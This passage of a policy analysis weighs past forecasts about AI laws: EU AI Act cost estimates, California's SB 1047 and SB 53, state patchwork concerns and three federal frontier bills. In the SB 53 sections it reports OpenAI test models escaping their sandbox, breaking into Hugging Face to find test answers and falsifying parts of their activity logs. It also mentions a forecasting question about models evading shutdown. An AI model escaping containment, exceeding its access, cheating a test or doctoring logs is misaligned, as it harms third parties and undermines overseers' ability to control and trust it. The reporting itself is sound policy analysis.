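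The share of high-risk systems therefore changes the answer by a factor of ten or more. Mueller seems to have agreed that it was decisive, saying in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021): "The debate rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk." He told Tech Monitor that the share would probably grow because the act's definitions were vague and regulators could extend the high-risk list. That is a fair reason to assume 15% or 20%, but hardly 100%. The 35% row is also too high, because the act covers only particular uses within a sector. For example, in education it covers software that marks students or decides whom to admit, but not every program a school uses.

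The last row of the table depends on how much of the required work companies would do without the law, which economists call business as usual. A company that sells medical software presumably tests its accuracy already, so a law that requires accuracy adds little to its costs. The half in that row is invented, and the true figure probably varies a lot between companies.

The two sides also disagreed about the cost to small businesses. Mueller's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, said a small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. CEPS thought he had added its top figure for setting up a quality management system (€330,000) to a year's maintenance (€71,400). A firm would pay that much only if it had no such system, and it would not pay the set-up cost again for its next product. The Commission left quality management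 out of its own estimate because most companies that make AI supposedly had such a system already. A five-person startup is less likely to have one than a medical device manufacturer.

Mueller could reply that €31 billion was too low in other respects. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) explains that the estimate excluded slower adoption of AI, lost investment in startups and a "brain drain" of entrepreneurs. CEPS acknowledged that reasonable researchers could arrive at higher or lower costs than it did. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, an analysis of costs to individual organisations, criticises the Commission's calculations and comments on the Center's.

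Mueller wrote that the EU AI Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. The act became law only in August 2024, and the main duties for high-risk systems were not due to apply until August 2026. Late in 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of them further. Companies spent something on preparation, but the compliance costs in his €31 billion calculation could not have arisen by the end of 2025.

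*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still cites the disputed 17% figure, as the possible share of "the total expense of an AI system", without restricting it to high-risk systems. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE has since put the cost of complying with the act at €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. That is about five times the yearly cost in the CEPS row, though for a later and larger market.

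The researchers were estimating the cost of rules for products like hiring software, because the 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models. None of these estimates therefore measures what the act costs a frontier developer.

### How accurate were cost forecasts for older regulations?

Economists have checked many forecasts of what environmental and workplace safety rules would cost. The best-known comparison, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), covers 28 rules, mostly American, that had direct cost estimates from both before and after they took effect. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

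Forecasts of the cost per unit, such as per factory or per tonne of pollution, were more accurate than forecasts of the total cost. For rules from the two main American agencies in the sample, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, overestimates of unit cost were about as common as underestimates. Forecasts of total cost were often too high because fewer factories cut their pollution than the agency had expected, or they cut it by less.

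Suppose an agency expects 1,000 factories to install a $1 million filter each, for a total of $1 billion. The filters cost what the agency expected, but only 700 factories install one, so the total is $700 million. The forecast was $300 million too high only because 300 factories didn't install filters and are still polluting. Harrington and colleagues therefore suspected that agencies had overestimated many of the benefits too.

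They also found that companies had sometimes invented cheaper ways to comply. This was particularly important for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, which let companies choose how to cut pollution. Forecasts of the unit cost of these rules were consistently too high.

Other reviews differ on the size of the error. Hodges (1997) looked at a dozen regulations in *Falling Prices*, written for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the American labour movement. In all but one case, the early estimates were at least double the actual cost. Some of those estimates came from the industries concerned. The US Office of Management and Budget reviewed 47 federal rules in 2005 and found that agencies had tended to overestimate both costs and benefits, and benefits more often. The forecast ratio of benefits to costs was too high for 22 rules, too low for 14 and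 about right for 11.

These reviews cover only rules that took effect and that researchers later studied. Researchers might be more likely to study a rule that proved ruinous, or the government might repeal it before anyone measured the cost, so the direction of the bias isn't obvious.

The record of past cost estimates gives some reason to reduce an industry's estimate for an AI law, but CalChamber and Encina gave no estimate to reduce. The record is more useful for showing where errors come from. Mueller's main mistake was applying a cost per system to far too many systems. Estimates also depend on what companies would have done without the rule, which Harrington and colleagues found that agencies often misjudged.

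AI differs from most of these cases in ways that could push costs up or down. Costs could rise because a safety test for a 2024 model may be useless for a 2026 model, whereas a chimney filter does the same job every year. They could fall because language models can draft much of the paperwork. The reviews measured direct costs such as equipment and labour, so they give no base rate for how often engineers move to Texas or companies decide not to release models.

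### What has SB 53 cost since January 2026?

Even research on the law's reporting duties lacks spending figures. Large developers must send the state confidential quarterly reports on catastrophic risks from models they use internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends more disclosure of this kind but leaves out "the time, staff, and resource costs". There is no public count of the people developers have hired to comply.

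The added cost of publishing a safety framework is probably small. According to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports, the major developers were already writing and publishing frameworks voluntarily, though not all reported consistently or in enough detail. Much of what the law requires was already normal practice for these companies, as accuracy testing was for some European firms.

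In August 2026 OpenAI described what it had spent on stronger security controls after its models broke into another company's systems. It gave no dollar figure, but Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes it as reporting "substantial engineering work", "great cost and delays to frontier research" and a need for "meaningful compute". SB 53 did not specifically require these controls. OpenAI was asking California to make monitoring and stronger security compulsory during training and testing, a year after lobbying against the bill.

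This is the best public evidence that a stricter law could be expensive, and it comes from a company that wanted one. It also gives some support to SB 1047's opponents, because that bill would have required security measures before training. OpenAI may have had mixed motives. Darren Kimura, the head of AI Squared, told Fortune that the new rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary. His company specialises in AI control systems, so he could gain from them too.

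Companies' conduct is easier to observe than their spending, but not by much:

- **Frameworks.** Large developers have to publish one, review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days, according to the National Law Review. They can still promise less than before. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger levels, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports.
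- **Incident reports.** Developers send them to Cal OES in confidence. Its first annual summary is not due until January 2027, so there is no public total.
- **Enforcement.** Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, under the penalty clause in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Attorney General Rob Bonta is investigating the OpenAI hack. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

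A developer can also face a penalty for breaking its own framework, which may give it a reason to keep its promises vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Outsiders would also struggle to detect one. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state depends on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. Mission Local reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

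Low costs could therefore mean either that SB 53 is efficient or that companies are doing little in response to it, like the 300 factories without filters.

The position in Europe is similar. Most leading Western developers signed the code of practice, which commits them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. No public totals exist for what they spend on compliance or how many incidents they report. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so a lack of fines would show very little yet.

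### Did the AI companies leave California?

OpenAI warned that SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and quoted Representative Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in the state. Chamber of Progress added in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that departing companies would take their tax revenue with them. Newsom vetoed the bill, so these predictions were never tested.

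SB 53 allows a partial test. In July 2026, KQED still described OpenAI as based in San Francisco. The following month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) called the state home to many of the world's leading AI developers. Investment hadn't left by the end of 2025 either. Crunchbase, the source of Encina's investment figure for 2023, estimated that Bay Area companies raised about $122 billion of the roughly $202 billion invested in AI worldwide in 2025, or about 60%, up from 52.6% in 2023.

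A few enormous investments in OpenAI and Anthropic dominate these figures, and a company with an office in San Francisco may spend the money it raises on data centres in Texas. The figures also cover a period before SB 53 took effect, although investors had known since September 2025 that it was coming. No published figures seem to separate SB 53's effect on where engineers live from the effects of taxes, rents and salaries.

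SB 53 is also much weaker than SB 1047. It lacks the earlier bill's audits and ban on dangerous deployments, and Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that it has no dedicated regulatory board. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in 2025 that a developer would have to disclose whether it could shut its model down, but would not have to be able to do so. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the committee. So the evidence counts against the idea that any frontier law would drive AI companies out of California, but it is weak evidence about the effects SB 1047 would have had.

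### Open-weight models and China

Fei-Fei Li wrote in August 2024 that SB 1047's restrictions would be a "death knell" for academic AI, because students and researchers depend on open-weight models (CalChamber). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said developers of open models might find the requirements "perhaps impossible to comply with".

Open-weight releases continued after the veto of SB 1047. In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the Legislature, OpenAI released two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. Both were probably far below SB 53's compute threshold, as most open-weight models are, so their release is weak evidence of how the law affects the largest ones. Meta moved in the other direction. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about which models it released openly. If SB 1047 had become law,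 a reader might easily have blamed it for that statement.

The same problem affects the predictions about China. In early 2025 CalChamber argued that SB 1047 would have weakened California's competitive position and helped foreign rivals take the lead in AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a powerful open-weight model, that January, less than four months after Newsom vetoed the bill. If Newsom had signed it, opponents could have cited R1 as proof that they were right.

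By September 2026 Wiener himself had told Mission Local that countless open models were free to download and that many came from overseas. This happened without SB 1047, so the bill can't have caused it. The bill might have strengthened the trend, as Ion Stoica feared, but no one can measure that now. SB 53's effects are weak evidence of what SB 1047 would have done, because SB 53 has no shutdown duty, which was Li's main stated reason for expecting developers to hold back.

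### A patchwork of state laws

Opponents had a better case when they warned about conflicting state rules. CalChamber called the American regulatory landscape "already-fragmenting" in April 2024, and OpenAI asked for federal rules "rather than a patchwork of state laws". By October 2026, AEI reports, California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier AI laws, and there was still no comprehensive federal law.

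The three laws have a lot in common, including safety frameworks and incident reports. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026) describes state AI policy in general as fragmented, but predicts that laws like RAISE and SB 53 will converge. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks that includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

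Some differences remain. A developer normally has 15 days to report an incident to California but 72 hours to report one to New York. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, calls the New York law "another unique state standard" and notes that a new state office can write further rules. For now, a company can avoid some of the trouble by following the strictest rule everywhere, such as by reporting incidents to both states within 72 hours. This would fail if one state required something that another prohibited, or if the states defined incidents very differently.

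Opponents have estimated the effects of state laws on algorithmic discrimination, but not of frontier AI laws. Crenshaw, who works for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs by 2030. Using a similar method, the Chamber estimated that such rules could mean 92,000 fewer jobs nationwide because small businesses would invest less in AI. Colorado's law concerns decisions about people, such as whom to hire, so these figures don't show what frontier laws would cost. In September 2025 two members of Andreessen Horowitz's policy and legal staff argued that proposals in California and New York risked imposing costs that reached far beyond those states and outweighed the local benefits (Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*). That comparison requires estimates of both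 costs and benefits, and nobody has a reliable figure for either.

A patchwork of state AI laws developed even though Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so the bill did not cause it. Other states might have copied SB 1047 if he had signed it, as New York and Illinois later followed SB 53.

### Have the laws delivered the promised safety?

Supporters promised that the laws would make dangerous AI incidents less likely or at least reveal them. In 2024 Anthropic expected three main benefits from SB 1047: companies would have to adopt safety plans and be honest about them, they would have a financial reason to make the plans work, and they would invest more in safety research. These predictions can't be tested for SB 1047. SB 53 kept the duty to publish a plan and the rule against misleading statements, but it has no equivalent of the clause that tied a developer's liability to the quality of its plan.

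Wiener made a more specific promise for SB 53 in the summer of 2025. His California State Senate press release said the bill "Mandates reporting of critical safety incidents" within 15 days, and gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples. A year later, both happened in a single incident while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that connected their closed test environment to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. They carried out about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

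A state official told lawmakers in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can also count, but not in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. Mission Local reports that the agents falsified parts of their activity logs. Someone could argue that this should have counted because the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. But the law also requires the deception to show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

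Wiener's promise was more accurate when he made it, before late amendments narrowed the reportable incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that those amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the final law protects far fewer people than its promoters suggest.

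The public learned about the hack anyway, because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI then let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate. They could examine only 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or internal investigation had worked. A compulsory audit might have covered these questions.

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the hack, and the bill's text partly supports him. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, and the bill's examples included a model acting on its own in ways no user requested. OpenAI could have replied that stealing test answers brought nobody closer to mass casualties. Even if Wiener is right, the report would have come after the incident. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored the bill, made the stronger claim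 that audits and other duties could have helped prevent such incidents. His claim is plausible but can't be tested, for the same reason as OpenAI's prediction that engineers would leave.

A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy "by about two years". Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047, so the estimate makes sense only if it includes measures that California still lacks, such as audits.

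Some supporters describe a more modest benefit. In Carnegie's report, Ziosi and others describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for future laws by trusting companies to manage the risks and letting the state verify their claims. They also write that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It will be easier to judge whether the state has learned much from the confidential reports after Cal OES publishes its first summary.

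Senator Andrew Gounardes promised that New York's RAISE Act would require big AI companies to have a safety plan to stop people from using their products to cause harm (eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*). The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

The table gives the main predictions and promises the marks used for other claims, as of December 2026.

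| Author | Claim | Depends on | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encina Advisors | much of California's AI industry closes or leaves | SB 1047 | untestable |
| OpenAI | engineers and entrepreneurs leave California | SB 1047 | untestable |
| Fei-Fei Li, in CalChamber | "death knell" for academic AI | SB 1047 | untestable |
| CalChamber | other countries could dominate AI | SB 1047 | untestable |
| CalChamber | state and federal AI rules are fragmenting | nothing | partly borne out |
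| Mueller | AI Act costs €31 billion within five years | AI Act | not borne out |
| American Innovators Network | businesses leave New York | RAISE Act, original text | untestable |
| Anthropic | compliance is feasible | SB 1047 | untestable |
| Anthropic | better prevention of serious risks | SB 1047 | untestable |
| Wiener, in California State Senate | companies must report major cyberattacks and loss of control | SB 53 | partly borne out |
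| Wiener, in California State Senate | protection for employees who reveal critical risks | SB 53 | partly borne out |
| Gounardes, in eWeek | safety plans keep AI products from hurting people | RAISE Act | not yet due |

Mueller's mark is the most open to dispute. He assumed that the law would apply much sooner than it did, so a lenient coder could count his five years from when the high-risk duties begin and treat his claim as not yet due. Even then, the claim would come true only if nearly all AI in Europe counted as high-risk, or if European spending on AI were about ten times what he assumed.

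## Do the groups disagree about risk, or about how to regulate it?

The companies that build frontier models disagree mostly about how to regulate them. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic both told California's politicians that AI-assisted weapons were a serious matter, but came to opposite conclusions about SB 1047. Some trade associations and academics also doubted the danger, but their letters seldom make clear how much those doubts affected their position.

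A supporter and an opponent of a frontier AI bill can differ on five questions:

- whether AI will gain a particular dangerous ability;
- when it will gain it;
- whether serious harm would follow;
- whether this law would reduce the harm by enough to justify its cost;
- which government should act.

### Equal risk, opposite positions

Suppose Ana and Ben both see a 60% chance that within ten years AI will be able to carry out a cyberattack that does $200 billion of damage. If it can, they both see a 5% chance that such an attack happens. They therefore expect the same loss:

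0.60 × 0.05 × $200 billion = $6 billion

They also agree that a proposed state law would cost $1 billion. Ana thinks it would prevent 30% of the loss, but Ben thinks it would prevent only 5%, because attackers would switch to foreign models.

Ana: 0.30 × $6 billion = $1.8 billion, so she supports the law

Ben: 0.05 × $6 billion = $0.3 billion, so he opposes it

Carla agrees with Ana about everything so far, but she thinks a federal law would prevent 50% of the loss for the same $1 billion. After costs, the state law is worth $0.8 billion to her and the federal law $2 billion. She puts the chance that Congress passes its law, which would replace California's, at 60% if California does nothing and 20% if California acts, because a state law would reduce the pressure on Congress.

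California acts: 0.2 × $2 billion + 0.8 × $0.8 billion = $1.04 billion

California waits: 0.6 × $2 billion = $1.2 billion

Carla therefore opposes the state law, even though she is as worried as Ana and thinks the law would work. Had she thought there was a 50% chance of Congress acting without California, she would have supported it.

People who disagree about risk can also take the same side. Someone who expects a loss of $600 million, a tenth of Ana's figure, might still support a law that only makes companies publish their safety plans. If the law prevents 5% of that loss, it saves $30 million, which is more than the $20 million it would cost in this example.

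Letters almost never contain numbers like these, so the best available evidence is what a group did when the bill changed or when the group changed its view of the danger.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's view of the danger hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, but its position on California's bills did. In July 2024 it was willing to support SB 1047 if Senator Wiener amended it. In August, after he had made many of the changes, it judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it wasn't certain. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, and KQED reported that the company was the first large AI company to do so.

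Dario Amodei told KQED that Anthropic had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because precise tests would be too rigid and soon out of date. This objection fits the early drafts better than the bill that passed, under which each developer would write its own testing plan. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it likewise preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

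Anthropic would still have preferred a federal law, but wrote that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Its reasoning is close to Carla's, except that it expected less of Congress. The company also had a commercial reason to endorse SB 53. It already published a safety policy and test results, so it would have to change little to comply. It feared that without a law, competition would give developers growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The change in the law is enough to explain Anthropic's change of position, but the new position also served its interests.

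OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but did not deny the danger. In its August 2024 letter, it supported the bill's focus on safe development and argued that the federal government should regulate AI as it does the telephone and the internet. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted that passage.

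If OpenAI's real objection was to state regulation, it should have welcomed an equally strict federal law. In its 2024 letter, OpenAI cited a federal bill it had endorsed, but that bill was much milder than SB 1047. It would have given Congress's backing to the US AI Safety Institute, which developers worked with voluntarily. A company can prefer federal regulation because federal agencies have more expertise or because it expects their rules to be weaker, and the letter is consistent with both.

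Later evidence is more favourable to OpenAI. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that in September 2026 OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. But by then it had also asked California for stricter rules, after its models hacked another company. Either OpenAI never preferred federal law in every case, or the hack weakened that preference.

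### From SB 1047 to SB 53

| | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | Most likely reason for any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | support if amended, then favourable on balance | endorsed | a lighter law |
| OpenAI | opposed | argued against state requirements | – |
| California Chamber of Commerce | opposed | opposed unless amended | a lighter law |
| Chamber of Progress | opposed | opposed | – |
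| Oakland Privacy | support if amended | supported | unknown |
| SEIU California | supported | supported | – |

The California Chamber of Commerce and its coalition wrote that they "greatly appreciate" the approach to transparency and liability in SB 53, compared with SB 1047. They still argued that small models can be as dangerous as large ones, so there is no sign that a new forecast of risk changed their position. Their interests hadn't changed much either. They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, for false statements to be punishable only if they were intentional or reckless, and for no separate transparency report on each new model. With these changes and their request to cover risky small models, the law would have covered more developers and required less of each.

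Wiener then narrowed the bill further, but KQED reported in September 2025 that large business and technology groups still opposed it. Perhaps they wanted it even narrower, or would have opposed any state law.

Chamber of Progress softened its language about runaway models in 2025 but still opposed a much weaker bill. Its objection to the burden on developers seems to have been reason enough, even if the association had become less sure that the danger was imaginary.

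Some supporters also had reasons that had little to do with catastrophe, and that a person who thinks a disaster very unlikely could share. The University of California is listed as a supporter of SB 53, which required the planners of CalCompute, the public computing cluster, to make reasonable efforts to place it within that university. In a collection of statements from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, argued that Americans need to trust AI "for America to win the AI race". Opponents had cited the same race against SB 1047. The head of Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, said SB 53 "democratizes AI".

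### How the Working Group dealt with missing evidence

In August 2024 Fei-Fei Li was one of SB 1047's best-known critics. A month later Governor Newsom vetoed the bill and asked her to help design what would follow it. She led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June.

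Newsom objected that SB 1047 was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. But evidence about disasters that haven't happened is hard to get. The International AI Safety Report calls the resulting choice the "evidence dilemma", because rules based on weak evidence may prove useless, while waiting for strong evidence may leave no time to act.

The Working Group recommended rules that would produce the evidence. Developers would disclose how they assess and reduce risks and would have to report serious incidents, while users could report problems voluntarily. Outside evaluators would check these disclosures, because a developer can only disclose what it knows. The group advised lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk so that the rules wouldn't cover every danger.

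The group supported this with two historical cases. Tobacco companies had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer. Energy companies had run simulations that predicted "speculative yet potentially irreversible" harms, and the group thought outside review could have helped limit the damage. The energy case is closer to AI, since the early evidence there was also a forecast. But in both cases the internal warnings turned out to be right. Companies must also have run many worst-case simulations of harms that never happened, so we can't tell from these two cases how often a warning should be believed.

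A worried person and a sceptic can both support disclosure rules if each expects the evidence to prove them right. Such rules are much less suited to someone who expects the danger next year, because the evidence might arrive too late. In its comment on the draft, Anthropic forecast powerful AI by perhaps the end of 2026 but still asked for "light-touch" disclosure rules. It called transparency a cheap way to learn more and pointed out that no law required developers to have a safety policy, "and therefore not all companies do".

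The Working Group did not endorse any bill, and both sides quoted its report in the debate over SB 53. Wiener presented the bill as a way to carry out the group's recommendations. The Chamber's coalition used the report's marginal-risk test to argue against the bill's definitions, and quoted the group's view that a compute threshold works best as "an initial filter". SB 53 has a compute threshold and does not require outside assessment, so neither side got everything the group had recommended. The report helped people agree on disclosure, but audits remained as controversial as before.

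### Sceptics and worried experts in the same study

A better way to find the source of a disagreement is to ask both sides for numerical estimates and then ask what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 study in which the Forecasting Research Institute did this. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group were specialists in AI or its risks, and most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions.

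The participants read and discussed each other's arguments over several weeks. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

| | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

After all that discussion, the worried group's estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics'.

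The researchers then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar organisation would conclude that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to narrow the gap by only about 5%, or one percentage point out of 20.

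The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried participants 40%, to a wider set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon things would go badly wrong, and how badly. The sceptics tended to expect the world to change slowly and people to have time to respond.

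None of the participants was trying to pass or stop a bill, so their disagreement about risk can't have been a lobbying tactic. But the researchers chose them because they disagreed, and 22 people can't show how divided AI companies or trade associations are. Extinction is also far more extreme than SB 1047's critical harms, and the two groups might have been much closer on those.

Even a gap this large doesn't settle whether to support a law. If an existential catastrophe killed all of the world's roughly 8 billion people, the sceptics' 0.12% estimate would mean nearly 10 million expected deaths. Someone who accepted that estimate could still support a law that imposed little burden and reduced the risk a little.

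Most of the study's near-term questions run until 2030, so few can be scored yet. The OpenAI models that broke into another company in July 2026 did some of what the METR question describes, but getting out of a test environment is different from surviving and spreading without help.

The institute has scored short-term questions from a larger tournament it ran in 2022. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. But the institute found no clear link between accuracy on the short-term questions and worry about extinction, so we can't use the results to decide which group to trust about 2100.

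### Three federal bills

By December 2026 members of Congress had proposed three serious frontier AI bills. The oldest, the FRONTIER Act, began as a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little to address the dangers. The two introduced a bill on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As *Congress moves at tech pace* explains, the bill would require anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Companies with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion of AI development spending over three years would also need a safety framework and yearly audits.

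That version would still have overridden some state laws. In a press release from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters praised its uniform standards as an alternative to fifty sets of state rules. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined her. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
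|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer |
| Who tests models | independent organisations | independent organisations | government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | no binding federal safety standards | approval before release | government safety standards |
| Can the government block a dangerous model? | yes | yes | yes |
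| Direct limits on the pace of AI development | no | no | yes |
| Stronger state laws | stay in force | stay in force | stay in force |

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, and the draft text of the SAFE AI Act appeared the same week, so most evidence of what groups think of these ideas is slightly older than the bills. On 16 September a coalition sent the Senate's leaders a letter setting out its minimum terms for a federal law. ARI (2026), a campaign group for AI regulation, published the letter. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had sponsored SB 1047, but also Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. They wanted binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further.

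The SAFE AI Act comes closest to these terms. The revised FRONTIER Act does not meet the first because it has no binding standards. Jacobs described her bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, wanted Utah to be able to set its own safeguards.

Anthropic took a different view of federal law. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. The court would have decided "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have had to consider the harm to the developer. The draft also had no standards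 for evaluators and would have overridden the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sided with Anthropic on SB 53, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

Calvin and Anthropic both think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about how easily a government should be able to stop a model. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than of it being unable to enforce rules against everyone. A company can hold that fear sincerely, but a self-interested company would also be expected to have it. Hashim acknowledges that the draft was better than July's FRONTIER Act on security, on models that escape containment and on AI that automates AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise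 enough" and would change.

### Has the dispute narrowed?

The dispute about whether AI can be dangerous has narrowed, at least among developers and lawmakers. In 2024 OpenAI, Meta and Google all fought or criticised SB 1047. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the statement Pacing the Frontier. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to control the pace of automated AI development. In September Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that he was glad the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation" (Schiff, 2026).

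Revell (2026), in *Top AI companies call for safety measures*, reported that critics still warned that regulation could stifle innovation. That objection is about the harm a law could do, and people can raise it whether or not they accept that AI is dangerous. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the companies' warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington".

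The dispute over which government should act has also changed. None of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws, although the need for uniform national rules had been one of the main arguments for July's FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft shows that some developers still want uniform rules.

Companies that agree about the danger still disagree about specific obligations. Anthropic is at odds with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

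Timing may become the hardest question for people who agree on the rest. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those rules would not apply until mid-2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027. If he is right, the only important part of the law in force when the law was needed would be the emergency power to halt a model, which would begin almost immediately.
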